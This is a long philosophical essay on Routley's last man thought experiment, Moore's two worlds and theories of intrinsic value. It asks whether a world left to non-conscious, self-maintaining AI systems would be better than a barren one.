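# The last man thought experiment and the value of a world left to non-conscious AI

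## The last man and the question about machine successors

The last man is a thought experiment in environmental ethics. The Australian philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the surname Sylvan, presented it at the World Congress of Philosophy in Varna, Bulgaria, in 1973. He imagined the last survivor of a worldwide collapse destroying every other living thing on Earth, and held that this would be wrong even though no other human would ever be worse off. Many philosophers agree, and a good number of them take this judgement as evidence that plants, species and ecosystems have a value that does not depend on anyone using, enjoying or even noticing them.

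Suppose that humans and animals die out and leave behind AI systems that keep themselves running but feel nothing. If a forest that nobody will ever see is worth something, a machine civilization that nobody will ever see might be worth something too, for the same reason. Or the forest might have something the machines lack. To decide, we have to know what about the forest makes destroying it wrong, and Routley says very little about that in his original paper.

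### Routley's two cases

In his short paper "Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?", reprinted in full in Attfield's *The Ethics of the Environment* (2008), Routley criticized a principle he found in a 1972 book by P. W. Barkley and D. W. Seckler, who offered it as a statement of Western liberalism. The principle was that people may do as they wish, provided that they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably. Routley called it the freedom principle, and also "basic (human) chauvinism", because it puts people first and everything else a bad last.

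Routley's counterexample to the freedom principle is the last man, the sole survivor of the collapse, who kills every animal and plant he can. Routley adds that the man may do it painlessly, "as at the best abattoirs". The man harms no other human being, since no one else is alive and no one will be born. But he does kill animals, and Routley himself noticed that "others" could also mean other sentient creatures. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, a close study of the example's logic, points out that on this wider reading the principle permits the act only if harming an animal means making it suffer. This is why the example makes the killing painless. Anyone who thinks that a painless death also harms an animal will say that the principle, read widely, already forbids part of what the last man does.

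Lamb sets the argument out as a modus tollens, the form of inference that rejects a claim because something false follows from it:

1. If the freedom principle is true, the last man's act is permissible.
2. The last man's act is not permissible.
3. So the freedom principle is false.

Routley could use an invented case because he thought correct ethical principles must hold in imagined situations as well as actual ones. The inference is valid, and the first premise is hard to deny on the narrow reading of "others", so the argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Routley gave no argument for that premise, remarking only that one need not hold "esoteric values" to think that Mr. Last Man behaves badly. Don Mannison, a philosopher at the University of Queensland and one of the first critics, asked what anybody could say to a person who did not share this reaction. Other critics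 share it but attribute it to something other than the worth of what the man destroys, such as his character.

Routley held that ethical systems differ when their core principles differ, and that the freedom principle belongs to the core of a whole family of systems, which he called the Western super ethic. If the principle fails, the whole family fails with it, and people need a new ethic. This further step is weaker than the modus tollens. Robert Elliot replied in 1978 that an existing theory, preference utilitarianism, can condemn the destruction. On that theory, an outcome is good when it satisfies somebody's desires, even if that person is no longer alive to feel satisfied. If someone in 1978 wants stands of mountain ash to exist in 2078, the trees' survival counts as good. Lamb answers for Routley that this makes the trees' value depend on what people happen to want, so if nobody cared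 about mountain ash, the theory would give no reason to object to its destruction. This is a fair criticism of Elliot's theory on other grounds, but it does not show that the theory gets the last man case wrong.

The second case, the last people, involves more people and different motives. A large last generation knows that radiation has ended all chance of reproduction. These people humanely exterminate every wild animal, empty the seas of fish, put all arable land under intensive cultivation and turn the remaining forests into quarries or plantations. Their reasons are ordinary ones. They may believe this is the way to salvation, be meeting reasonable needs, or want to keep everyone employed so that nobody broods on the approaching end. Routley judges that they too have behaved badly.

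A defender of the freedom principle could answer the last man case by adding a third condition, that nobody may wilfully destroy natural resources. This would rule out what the last man does, since his destruction seems wanton. It would not rule out what the last people do, because they act, in Routley's phrase, "for the best of reasons". The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott retold the case in 1979 with a last generation acting out of bitterness, and Lamb objects that this loses the point of the example. Lamb also finds a second use for the case, because the last people gain food, work and some peace of mind from what they do. Condemning them therefore means judging that what they destroy outweighs those benefits, whereas condemning the last man requires no weighing. That makes the judgement easier to resist, since a reader may be sure that the last man does wrong but much less sure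 about a doomed population that ploughs up the last meadow to eat.

Later accounts often present the 1973 paper as an argument that nature has intrinsic value, meaning value for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, for example, attributes this explanation of why the last man acts wrongly to Routley, citing the 1973 paper and a later one. Lamb found no such claim in the 1973 paper. Routley says there that the act is wrong "on environmental grounds" but does not specify them. His one suggestion for repairing the freedom principle is to forbid both the extermination of species and acts that would harm people if any were present. He called this beginning "none too adequate".

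The claim about value came in 1980, in "Human Chauvinism and Environmental Ethics", which Routley wrote with Val Routley. They paired the freedom principle with a second principle that they also attributed to the Western tradition, that only things that are of use or concern to humans, or that are products of human labour or ingenuity, have any value. They used the same two cases against both principles, and added to the description of the last people that these people had "destroyed much of value". The Routleys developed their own theory of how there can be value with nobody left to do the valuing. As worded, the second principle oddly makes it easier to attribute value to an AI system, which is a product of human ingenuity, than to a wild forest nobody cares about.

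McShane (2009), in *Environmental Ethics*, a survey of the field, describes how widely early environmental philosophers argued from the last man case to intrinsic value. In her version, a dying person can press a button that destroys the rest of life on Earth. If nature matters only because of human interests, pressing the button is not wrong, since no humans will be left. The early writers thought it was wrong, and concluded that nature must have value in its own right. McShane also reports the objection that this conclusion does not follow, because value could still depend on interests that are not only human, for example those of all sentient beings. The last man case does not rule this out, because the man kills the animals along with the trees.

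### Moore's beautiful and ugly worlds

The idea of testing for value by imagining a world without people is older than Routley. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that nobody would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He allowed that people speak of beauty as objective, but thought they meant only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists without relation to any mind. Moore (1903) replied in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* that he did think it rational to aim at producing beauty that no human being could contemplate.

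Moore asks the reader to imagine two worlds. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, the sea, trees, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion. The other is a heap of filth containing everything most disgusting, with no redeeming feature. No human being has ever lived in either or ever can, so nobody will enjoy the first or hate the second. Moore thought it was still better that the beautiful world should exist, and hoped that some readers would agree with him "in this extreme instance".

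Moore granted that real choices never look like this one, and that some of their effects on conscious beings should come before mere beauty. His argument needed only the claim that people would have a duty to make the world more beautiful if nothing better were attainable. If that claim is true, Sidgwick's restriction fails. Moore argued that it also follows that beauty adds value even to a world full of admirers, beyond the value of their enjoyment.

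The example uses a general procedure that philosophers call the method of isolation, which Moore describes in *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book. To find out whether a thing has intrinsic value, we imagine it existing "in absolute isolation" and ask whether its existence would still be good. To compare two things, we imagine each alone. Moore thought that the method guards against two mistakes. The first is to call a thing good in itself when people merely cannot do without it. Imagining a world that contains only that thing shows that it has no value of its own. The second is to assume that if one part of a valuable whole is worth nothing alone, the other parts must hold all the value. Moore rejected this assumption because, by his principle of organic unities, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, pleasure by itself may be worth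 far less than an enjoyment containing the same amount of pleasure, even if nothing else in the enjoyment has any value on its own.

Lamb sees the last man as the same kind of test as Moore's two worlds. Moore stipulates that no human will ever see either world, and Routley gets the same result by letting the last human die. In both cases, nothing left in the world can be useful to people, so any value it has must be of another sort. Lamb looked for a place where Routley acknowledged the parallel and found none. But Moore compares two states of the world, while Routley judges a man's act, and people can condemn an act for many reasons besides the worth of what it leaves behind. Moore's test is the closer model for the question about machine successors, which is about how good a certain future would be.

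Moore's beautiful world is also less reliable than Routley's last man as a report of what people think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, it was among the most contested claims in *Principia Ethica* in the years after the book appeared. Later in the same book, Moore wrote that beauty alone has little value and perhaps none, and he afterwards gave up his claim about the beautiful world. Routley's example has held up better, possibly because it includes a person who does wrong.

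### Three worlds with nobody watching

A thing has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is useful as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a wild plant, which may have instrumental value because it supplies a medicine or pleases people who look at it. If it would be worth something even without these uses, it also has intrinsic value. Most writers add that intrinsic value gives people a direct moral reason to protect the thing, though other reasons may outweigh it. McShane notes a narrower usage, in which intrinsic value can depend only on a thing's internal properties, not on its relations to other things. The last man thought experiment concerns the broader sense.

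Intrinsic value is different from moral considerability, which means counting morally in one's own right, so that people must take one's interests into account. McShane observes that if things without interests can have intrinsic value, then a thing can have such value without being morally considerable. In a 1965 article on rights that Lamb quotes, H. J. McCloskey wrote that the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, but it would not be a duty *to* the painting. Routley similarly held that it can be wrong to mutilate a tree even if the tree has no right against it. Whether machine successors are beings whose interests count is therefore a separate question from whether a world with them is better than a world without them, and someone can answer no to the first and yes to the second.

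Consciousness means having any experience at all. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), an attempt to estimate the chance that AI systems are conscious, uses the standard definition that there is something it is like to be the system. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A creature that saw colours but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious without being sentient.

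Routley's original last man case is a poor test of whether non-sentient life has value, because the man's victims include sentient animals. People who think that only sentient beings count can condemn him for the animals' sake and stay indifferent to the trees. The Routleys recognized this difficulty in their 1980 paper, remarking that an answer to the animal liberationists would need different examples, such as "a wilderness devoid of sentient individuals". Donald Scherer took up this style of argument in 1982 with three imaginary planets, which Attfield describes: Lifeless; Flora, whose organisms photosynthesize, repair themselves and reproduce; and Fauna, whose organisms can also move and perceive. Scherer found nothing intrinsically wrong with destroying Lifeless. He thought most people would judge differently about Flora, and would thereby grant intrinsic value to a planet on which nothing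 perceives anything. Attfield, who is sympathetic, admits that not everyone shares these judgements.

Three worlds of this kind allow a cleaner comparison than Routley's:

- The **mindless living world** is an Earth with plants, fungi and microbes but no creature that has experiences. It is close to Scherer's Flora.
- The **machine world** is an Earth run by AI processes that maintain themselves: they generate their own power, repair and replace their own hardware, and pursue whatever goals they have. They have no experiences, and nobody is there to observe them. To keep the comparison simple, suppose that no organisms survive alongside them.
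- The **barren world** is rock and gas, with neither life nor machines. It is the baseline.

None of the three worlds contains, or will ever contain, anyone who suffers, feels joy or observes. The questions are whether the mindless living world is better than the barren one, and whether the machine world is better than the barren one for the same reason. How the people and animals disappeared, and how great a loss that was, is a separate matter.

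In the thought experiment, we stipulate that the machines feel nothing, but nobody can currently establish this about real AI. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, reports that researchers have proposed hundreds of theories of consciousness and agree on none of them, and that recent modelling puts the chance that an AI system is conscious anywhere from 1 to 80 percent, depending on the assumptions. This is partly because the theories disagree about what kind of fact would settle the question. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that one theory can count a system as conscious while another counts it as unconscious, and that views tying consciousness to the non-computational workings of living bodies rule out current AI systems altogether. In a survey cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), AI researchers gave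 a median credence of 1 percent that AI with subjective experience existed by 2024, and 70 percent that it would exist by 2100.

Stipulating that the machines feel nothing isolates the disputed point, which is whether value can exist without experience. If the machines could feel, even someone who cared only about feeling would have reason to care how their world went. The case also has practical relevance, since Hoel proposes building AI systems so that no credible theory of consciousness could apply to them.

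### The argument from forests to machines

Hoel argues that provably non-conscious AI would be safer partly because it could not be an end in itself, so neither people nor AIs would have any reason to replace humanity with a successor species. This assumes that nothing without consciousness is valuable for its own sake. Many of the philosophers who condemn the last man reject that assumption in the case of trees. If they are right, then even if the machines feel nothing, it does not follow from this alone that a world of machines would be worthless.

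A defender of the machine world can go further and turn the last man's lesson into a positive argument by analogy, with F standing for whatever feature gives unobserved nature its value:

1. The mindless living world has intrinsic value because it has feature F.
2. The machine world has F.
3. So the machine world has intrinsic value.

The conclusion is only that the machine world is better than the barren one. A defender of the argument need not think the machine world is as good as the living one, or good enough to make up for the loss of humanity. But even this conclusion requires a strong reading of the first premise, on which F is enough for value wherever it occurs. If F merely contributes to the value of a living whole, the argument fails. This is possible under Moore's principle of organic unities, on which a feature might add a great deal of value alongside other features and none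 without them. A forest's self-repair, for example, could matter because the forest is alive and ancient.

The last man's lesson may not be limited to natural things. In 1974 Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's at the Australian National University, applied a version of the case to works of art. He suggested that if everyone were certain to die next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would have further cause for regret if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same moment. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. Those who do already accept that some artefacts can matter after everyone is gone, but a painting is not much like a power grid, and the regret may have more to do with the painters than the paintings.

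The literature on the last man suggests at least eight candidates for F. Life is the most obvious, since Routley describes the last man as eliminating "every living thing". If F is life, the second premise looks false. Routley remarked in passing that artefacts are not alive, and a defender of the machine world would have to show that self-maintaining machines are an exception.

Goal-directedness and self-maintenance are more promising for the machines. McShane explains that the American philosopher Holmes Rolston counts any organism's striving towards its biologically given goals as a kind of valuing, so every organism is a valuer. A related view is that a plant has a good of its own, a standard by which things go well or badly for the plant itself. Drought is bad for an oak whether or not anybody wants the oak. Self-repair was one of the marks by which Scherer distinguished Flora from Lifeless,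 and the machine world has it by definition. It is harder to say whether the machines' goals are their own in the way that an oak's are.

Beauty, complexity and diversity come from the complaint against the last people, who have "simplified" the natural ecosystems and will leave behind an "ugly" place. Whether the machine world has these features depends on how its inhabitants build it. Endless identical halls of processors would have little diversity, however complex their computations. Beauty also raises a difficulty because Moore's beautiful world included mountains, stars and sunsets, and the barren world could have all three. If beauty is F, then bare rock has some value too, the last man leaves behind more of value than Routley supposed, and a machine civilization that covered the mountains with solar panels might make the world worse.

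Natural history and wildness are the candidate sources of value that machines are least likely to have. In an essay in Attfield's collection, Alan Holland calls nature good, and by "nature" he means the particular historical world. Rolston objects to wiping out a species partly because doing so disrespects the processes that produced living things. Routley wanted some of the earth's surface kept free of substantial human interference, even interference that improves it. Machines designed by people seem to have the wrong origin to qualify on any of these views. But history is a relation to earlier events and wildness is a relation to human control, so two forests could be identical down to the last leaf and differ in both. Moore, who held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, would have had to call them equally good. Anyone who denies machines this value because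 of their origin has to reject Moore's view and consider the past when imagining a world in isolation.

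## The Routleys' view that value needs no valuer

Life, beauty, complexity and the other candidates for F can make an unobserved forest valuable only if things can have value when nobody is left to value them. Many people doubt that they can, because they think of value as something like price. A house has a price because somebody would pay for it, and it would have no price if all the buyers disappeared. If value works the same way, then the forest, the machines and the bare rock are all worth nothing once the last valuer is dead. Richard and Val Routley answered this objection in two papers. In 1979 they criticized an argument that ties value to human interests, and in 1980 they gave their own account of how value depends on valuers.

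### From valuers to human interests

Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), examined the claim that ethics has to reduce to human interests because no other view makes sense. They thought that one argument lay behind much of this thinking, although they had never seen anyone state its premises. Slightly reworded, it runs:

- A. Valuers' preference rankings determine what has value.
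- B. Valuers' interests determine their preference rankings.
- C. Valuers are humans (or, in another version, persons).
- D. So the interests of humans (or persons) determine what has value.

"Determine" has to mean "fully determine", since human interests could partly influence value without threatening environmental ethics. On that reading, the argument is valid, and its conclusion would imply that the last man destroys nothing of value, because the forest serves no human interest after his death.

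The Routleys revise premise A because people can prefer what they themselves regard as less valuable, as when someone skips a friend's funeral to watch a match. They replace preference rankings with the *value* rankings of appropriate valuers and adjust B to match. They also doubt C, since some valuers may not be human. Replacing "humans" with "persons" would secure C only if "person" were redefined to cover every valuer. But they are willing to let C stand because they think the main problem is B.

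B resembles the central premise of egoism, the theory that everybody always acts selfishly. The egoist reaches this conclusion by arguing that people act on their own preferences and that those preferences always reflect self-interest. The usual reply is that a preference can be mine without being for my benefit. Routley and Routley make the same reply about groups: humans may do all the ranking and still rank something above human advantage. One of their examples is an environmentalist who works to save a wilderness he never expects to see.

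Someone could answer that the environmentalist does benefit, because he likes knowing that the wilderness exists. The Routleys reply that if "interests" has its ordinary sense of advantage, he is a counterexample to B. If the word covers anything a person values, B is true, but D means only that valuers' values determine what has value, which is a platitude. The argument looks convincing only if the reader switches between the two senses. This seems right, and most philosophers already accept the corresponding point about egoism. The reply defeats the argument for D but doesn't show that any forest has value.

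Replacing "humans" in premise C with "sentient creatures" gives the broader conclusion that the interests of sentient creatures determine what has value. The Routleys call this animal chauvinism. The conclusion still depends on premise B, which is no more plausible than before, since people can value things that do no sentient creature any good.

They add a second objection, which they trace to Aristotle. If a theory holds that things are valuable only as means to the interests of sentient creatures, then furthering those interests must itself be valuable, or the theory could not explain why the means matter. If it is valuable only as a means to something else, the same problem arises for that further thing, and so on without end. If it is valuable for its own sake, the theory already includes one intrinsic value, and there is no longer any logical objection to including more.

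A careful sentientist can accept all this and avoid the regress by saying openly that only the welfare of sentient creatures has intrinsic value. Routley and Routley allow that the equivalent position about humans is possible, and object only that its arbitrariness is too obvious. So whether sentientism is defensible depends on whether it is arbitrary to draw the line at sentience.

### Three conditions on drawing the line

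The Routleys had a test for arbitrariness. They designed it for people who restrict moral concern to humans by pointing to some feature that humans have. They required such a feature to meet three conditions:

1. At least all properly functioning humans have it, including infants and people who cannot read or do logic.
2. Nothing that is not human has it.
3. It justifies the cut-off without circularity, by explaining why people may use whatever lacks it as a mere instrument.

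The Routleys tested about thirty features and concluded that none passed. Consciousness meets the first condition, since infants and professors both have it, but fails the second, because other animals are conscious too. The Routleys hold that it also fails the third, but give no separate argument. Their thinking is clearer in their discussion of rationality, where they ask why the ability to reason should admit a creature to the "Moral Club" when the ability to mix concrete does not.

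The concrete mixer example is a good answer to someone who prizes rationality, but a weak one to someone who prizes consciousness. A sentientist accepts that consciousness fails the second condition, because she wants animals included. On the third condition, she can say that nothing is ever good or bad from the point of view of a thing without experience, so using it as an instrument takes nothing away from it. She may be wrong, but this is the kind of explanation the third condition requires.

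The Routleys give sentience a special place. They hold that an obligation not to cause suffering makes no sense for a tree or a rock. They picture obligations as nested rings, with intelligent social creatures at the centre, where every kind of obligation applies, and trees and rocks further out, where only a few do. By stipulation, the inhabitants of the machine world cannot suffer, so they fall outside the ring for suffering. They could still belong in the outer rings, since those include things that cannot suffer, such as rocks.

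Several of the thirty features have also become less distinctively human. In 1979 the Routleys did not mark using English, making jokes or asking questions about morality as failing the second condition, presumably because no non-human could do them. AI systems now do all three. By the Routleys' standard, this does not improve the moral standing of AI systems, because the Routleys thought these abilities failed the third condition anyway.

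### Judging a world of plants from outside

The Routleys' opponents object that if D is false and human interests do not determine value, then values must exist independently of all valuers, and people must detect them with some special moral sense. The Australian philosopher John Passmore, the Routleys' most frequent target, thought that views of this kind led to mysticism. Routley and Routley reply that the choice between human interests and detached values is a false one, because it assumes B again. A thing can have value partly because of a valuer without having to serve that valuer. In *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, Hyde (2018) distinguishes value assigned *by* us from value *for* us. A species may have the first kind without the second if we value it even though its existence does us no good.

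"Human Chauvinism and Environmental Ethics" (1980), which Lamb quotes at length, sets out the Routleys' positive theory. They reject objectivism, on which a thing has its value independently of valuers, much as it has its mass. They think objectivists have to invent a special intuition to explain how anyone finds out about values. They also reject subjectivism, which reduces a thing's value to the psychological states of the people who value it. They call their own view "nonjective", meaning neither objective nor subjective.

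The Routleys' main example is a world that contains only plants, in great variety, and in which no valuer ever lives. They call it "a fine world". Unlike the shape of its leaves, which does not depend on a perceiver, its being fine does depend on a valuer, but that valuer can be in another world, such as ours. People who say that such a world is better than bare rock apply standards they hold in this world, and they don't need to be in the other world for those standards to apply to it.

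This is the best reason to think that a world without valuers can have value. It draws on the fact that everyone judges futures they will not be in, as a woman does when she plants an oak that will mature long after her death. The price comparison does not account for this, because a price needs a market at the time of sale, whereas people can judge how good a situation is from any time or place.

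The Routleys then make the more disputed claim that the valuer need not be actual. It is enough for a suitable valuer to exist in some possible world, meaning a complete way things could have been. The motive goes back to Routley's 1973 remark that the blue whale's survival should not depend on "what they see on television". If value required actual valuing, a species that nobody ever noticed or cared about would have no value.

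However, for any wasteland there is a possible valuer who adores it. The Routleys' own example is the spokesman of a local development association. They therefore deny that any valuer will do, and say that which valuer counts depends on the values concerned. Lamb points out that, on this view, if a thing has value, then some possible valuer appreciates it, but a possible valuer's appreciation never guarantees that a thing has value.

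This protects the theory from the developer, but if the right valuer is whichever one gets the value right, then valuers do nothing to make things valuable. The view becomes hard to tell apart from the objectivism it was meant to replace. Mathews (2010), in *Environmental Philosophy*, reports that critics soon found the appeal to possible valuers strained. On her reading, the forest has value after humanity's end because humans would value it if they existed.

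The Routleys distanced themselves from objectivism in two ways. They held that a value judgement is true or false only relative to an evaluative framework, though people can compare and criticize frameworks. They also denied that values exist as entities. J. L. Mackie had argued that objective values would be entities utterly unlike anything else in the universe. The Routleys replied that the same could be said of transfinite ordinals, the numbers mathematicians use to count past infinity, and that nobody rejects those for that reason.

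Routley once compared value with colour. On the standard account that Hyde describes, a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions, so a tomato stays red in a closed cupboard. Value might likewise depend on how suitable valuers would respond, even if no valuers exist. By 1994 Routley, now called Sylvan, preferred to compare value with shape. Lamb suggests this was because such accounts of colour make the right observers' responses sufficient for a thing to be red, and Sylvan never accepted that valuers' responses were sufficient for value.

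On the Routleys' theory, the absence of valuers does not rule out value in the machine world, just as it does not rule out value in the plants. Whether the machine world has value depends on its features and on which evaluative framework stands up best to criticism. The factors in the Routleys' own framework are the diversity of systems and creatures, naturalness, and the integrity, stability and harmony of systems, with each factor limiting the others. A machine world could score well on stability and integrity, and perhaps on diversity, but would score badly on naturalness. Since the factors are meant to trade off, a poor score on one would not obviously mean that the world has no value.

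### Theories that need an actual valuer

Don Mannison rejected the whole approach. Lamb reports that he held that a world without valuers automatically has no values. If this means that value lasts only as long as someone is there to value things, neither a mindless living world nor a machine world is any better than a barren one. It also means that a last man who protects the forest until he dies leaves behind nothing better than one who arranges for it to burn. Mannison can consistently accept this consequence, since he did not share the intuition against the last man.

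Elliot, who had defended preference utilitarianism against Routley, still tied value to actual valuers but did not require them to exist at the same time as what they value. In *Why Preserve Species?* (1980) he examined whether species have value beyond what their loss does to individual members. The subjectivism he proposed there, in the passage Lamb quotes, requires only that "at some time or other there exists an individual who values X". People alive now can therefore give value to a forest that outlasts them, and the last man does wrong by destroying it. Elliot later extended this view to worlds where evolution never produced a conscious creature. Such a world has value because people in the actual world value it when they think about it.

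On Elliot's theory, the machine world's value depends entirely on what valuers care about at some time. If some people today value the continuation of a machine civilization for its own sake, it has value even though the machines feel nothing, but it has none if nobody ever does, however intricate it becomes. Forests have more value only because more people love them. A successful advertising campaign for machine successors could therefore add to the value of the far future, which is what Routley was complaining about when he mentioned television.

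People will also disagree, with some valuing the machine world for itself and others appalled by it. Lamb notes that a subjectivist must then say either that the disputed thing is both valuable and vile, which is hard to make sense of, or that it is valuable for one person and vile for another. The second option is more plausible, but it gives no single answer to whether the machine world is better than bare rock.

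Callicott also holds that human feeling generates all value, but he thinks the object of that feeling need not be human. In the blog post *J. Baird Callicott on Value*, KBJ (2008) quotes Callicott's 1980 argument that if we can value people for their own sake, we can value land in the same way. KBJ takes the passage to show that a subjectivist can still distinguish what is valuable for its own sake from what is valuable as a means.

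This argument applies to more than land. If people can value a marsh for itself, they can presumably value a machine civilization for itself. Callicott's account of where value comes from gives no reason for or against doing so, because the fact that people can value something does not show whether it deserves to be valued. To favour the marsh over the machine civilization, Callicott also needs his ethical theory of land.

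In *Intrinsic Value in Nature* (1995), Callicott asks what an ethic of this kind can do for nature that a human-centred one cannot. He reports that Bryan Norton, another American environmental philosopher, thinks it can do nothing more, provided we take a broad and long enough view of human interests. Norton's answer counts the benefits that future generations get from healthy ecosystems, so it does not apply to a world without future people. A choice between leaving behind forests, machines or rock in such a world therefore reveals a difference between the two ethics that ordinary conservation may hide.

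People can make that choice without settling every question about the nature of value. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, distinguishes a weak sense of intrinsic value, which is neutral about moral standing and the nature of value, from stronger senses that require moral standing or objective value. She thinks biodiversity plausibly has intrinsic value in the weak sense but probably not in either of the strong senses. The claim that the machine world is better than the barren one requires only the weak sense. Elliot, Callicott and the Routleys could all accept that claim, though on different grounds, but Mannison could not.

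### Weber's last possible person

The logician Zach Weber raised the opposite objection, that the Routleys conceded too much to valuers. In *The Modal Last Man* (2011), a blog post written after hearing Lamb speak, he argues that the last man case was supposed to separate the trees entirely from human projects, and that making their value depend on possible people ties them to humanity again. Weber instead imagines the last *possible* person. Every other possible world is empty of people, and this man spends his remaining time cutting down trees for fun. Weber thinks that anyone who condemns the original last man should condemn this one too, even though no possible valuer is left to give the trees value.

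Lamb replied in the comments under the post. He agreed that the man acts wrongly, but said he could make that judgment because he was himself an actual person thinking about the case. He read Routley as requiring only that it be possible for someone to recognize a thing's value and defend it within a theory. In his view, anyone who claims that the trees are valuable even where this is impossible is simply an objectivist. Weber accepted the label and called his position "a blunt objectivism", while granting that each of us is someone and cannot help seeing the world as someone.

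Weber later turned the problem into a dilemma for every version of the thought experiment. If the last man stays too close to human concerns, our condemnation of him may only express those concerns, so it is not evidence of intrinsic value. If the case takes him too far from them, words like "valuable" lose their meaning because nothing connects them to how anyone uses them. Weber suspected that no ordinary example could avoid both problems.

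His proposed repair is an "ultramodal" last man, who is the only person in any world, possible or impossible. It draws on Routley's other work in metaphysics and in non-classical logic, where philosophers reason about impossible situations without concluding that everything is true in them. An impossible case might then meet both of the demands that no possible case could meet together. But the repair is no use to philosophers who reject reasoning about impossible worlds, and a reaction to an impossible situation is weaker evidence than a reaction to a merely strange one.

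The repair may also be unnecessary. Hyde distinguishes value assigned by us from value for us, and on that distinction it is harmless for the person judging the case to have a human standpoint. Only human interests inside the imagined case would undermine it, and the last man case can exclude those using only possible worlds.

The dilemma is more troublesome for machines than for forests. If the imagined machines carry on human science and music, we may judge their world good largely out of pride in our own achievements. If their activities are so alien that nobody could say what would count as those activities going well, it is unclear what we would mean by calling their world good.

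### Whether an AI that ranks outcomes is a valuer

The machine world may contain valuers, although it has so far been treated as having none. Its inhabitants feel nothing, but they pursue goals, and to do that they may well rank outcomes as better or worse. If they do, and if valuing is just ranking outcomes, then they are valuers, and even Mannison's principle no longer rules out that their world has value.

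The Routleys did not think that valuers had to be human. In *A Critique of Deep Ecology* (1985), Sylvan lists the belief that humans are not the only things that have value or bestow it as one mark of a deeper environmental position. But the 1979 distinction between preference and value rankings suggests that ranking alone is not enough to make something a valuer. A valuer can rank one thing higher in value and still choose another. A chess program cannot, because it only scores positions and picks the highest score, with no further view about whether winning matters. A more advanced AI perhaps could, if it kept a record of what it judges to be valuable separate from the scores that drive its actions.

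A non-conscious AI's lack of feeling is a more serious obstacle to counting it as a valuer. According to Lamb, Sylvan held in 1986 that people first come to know values through feeling and desire, as they come to know colours through sight, and that theory then corrects and extends what they have felt. He denied that this takes any special moral sense. A non-conscious AI could have the theory but not the feelings it starts from. It would be like a colour-blind technician who learns the colour categories from people who see them, then uses a spectrometer to classify colours correctly. Mathews goes further and says the Routleys conceded that valuing takes some form of mind or consciousness. If she is right, an AI that feels nothing is not a valuer, even if it classifies values well.

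Whether an AI counts as a valuer matters little on the Routleys' theory. They hold that a valuer's approval never makes a thing valuable, so an AI that ranks its own civilization above everything else has no more authority than the developers' spokesman. The question matters a great deal for Elliot, who holds that the valuer alone determines a thing's value. Suppose an AI ranks outcomes only by how many paperclips they contain. If it counts as a valuer, a planet covered in paperclips has intrinsic value, at least for that AI, and so does anything else that some program scores highly for its own sake. Elliot could avoid this by requiring valuers to be conscious. The machine world would then have only the value that people or other conscious creatures gave it while they were alive.

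## Biocentrism and ecocentrism: value in living things and ecosystems

The Routleys' theory allows a world to have value with no valuer in it, but it is less definite than biocentrism and ecocentrism about what the value of a forest consists in. According to biocentrism, every living thing is morally considerable, whether or not it is sentient. According to ecocentrism, wholes such as species and ecosystems have intrinsic value. Both imply that the mindless living world is better than the barren one, but for different reasons, and those reasons matter when we apply the theories to machines.

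### Whether a tree has interests

The dispute over biocentrism grew out of Feinberg's (1974) paper *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, which asked what kinds of things can have rights. Feinberg's answer, which he called the interest principle, was that only beings with interests can. Other people must be able to represent a right-holder and do it some good, and if a thing has no interests, there is nothing to represent or promote. For example, custodians look after the Taj Mahal for the sake of a nation's pride or of art lovers, not for the building's own sake.

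Feinberg thought that many animals pass this test but plants do not. On his account, interests are made up of desires and aims, and a desire requires at least a rudimentary belief, because to want something is to believe either that it has a desired feature or that it will lead to something else one wants. Since trees have no beliefs, he concluded that they have no desires and therefore no interests.

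Feinberg argued that trees need water only in the sense that a car needs oil. In this sense, a thing needs whatever it cannot reach its goals or perform its functions without, but running out of oil is no tragedy for the car. In a second sense, a thing needs whatever it would be worse off without, and only a being with interests can have such needs. Feinberg denied that trees have needs of this second kind because he thought that human interests assign plants their functions. He treated talk of flourishing in the same way. When a gardener pinches off dead flowers before they seed, the bush blooms again and people call it flourishing, even though she has frustrated its own tendency to produce seeds. Feinberg thought that the gardener's interest in the bush was the thing thriving.

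The example can also be used against him. The bush has a tendency that the gardener did not give it and can thwart, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people assign plants their functions. In the mindless living world, roots would still draw up water with nobody there to assign them that function. Feinberg's explanation of why mere things have no good of their own also contains a tension. He says that they lack a "conative life", but his list of what such a life can include starts with conscious wishes and ends with "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments". Trees seem to have all three of these.

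The American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster replied in 1978 with "On Being Morally Considerable", which Attfield reprints. Goodpaster separated rights from moral considerability, which is wider, so Feinberg could be correct about who has rights without having settled who counts. He insisted that plants have needs of their own, and that it makes sense to speak up for a tree's need for sun and water when somebody proposes to pave the ground around it. As Attfield explains the argument, it rests on beneficence being central to ethics. If morality is largely about doing good to others, then anything with a good of its own is a candidate for moral considerability, and every living thing has a good of its own. Goodpaster did not believe that plants feel. He also did not think that everything that counts must count equally, and he used a separate term, moral significance, for how much a thing counts.

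Goodpaster also suggested that the capacity to feel evolved because it helps organisms avoid threats to their lives, so feeling may be secondary to something more important. This is not very persuasive, because what a capacity evolved for does not settle what it is worth. People who enjoy music, for example, probably think the enjoyment is worth having whatever the capacity for it evolved to do.

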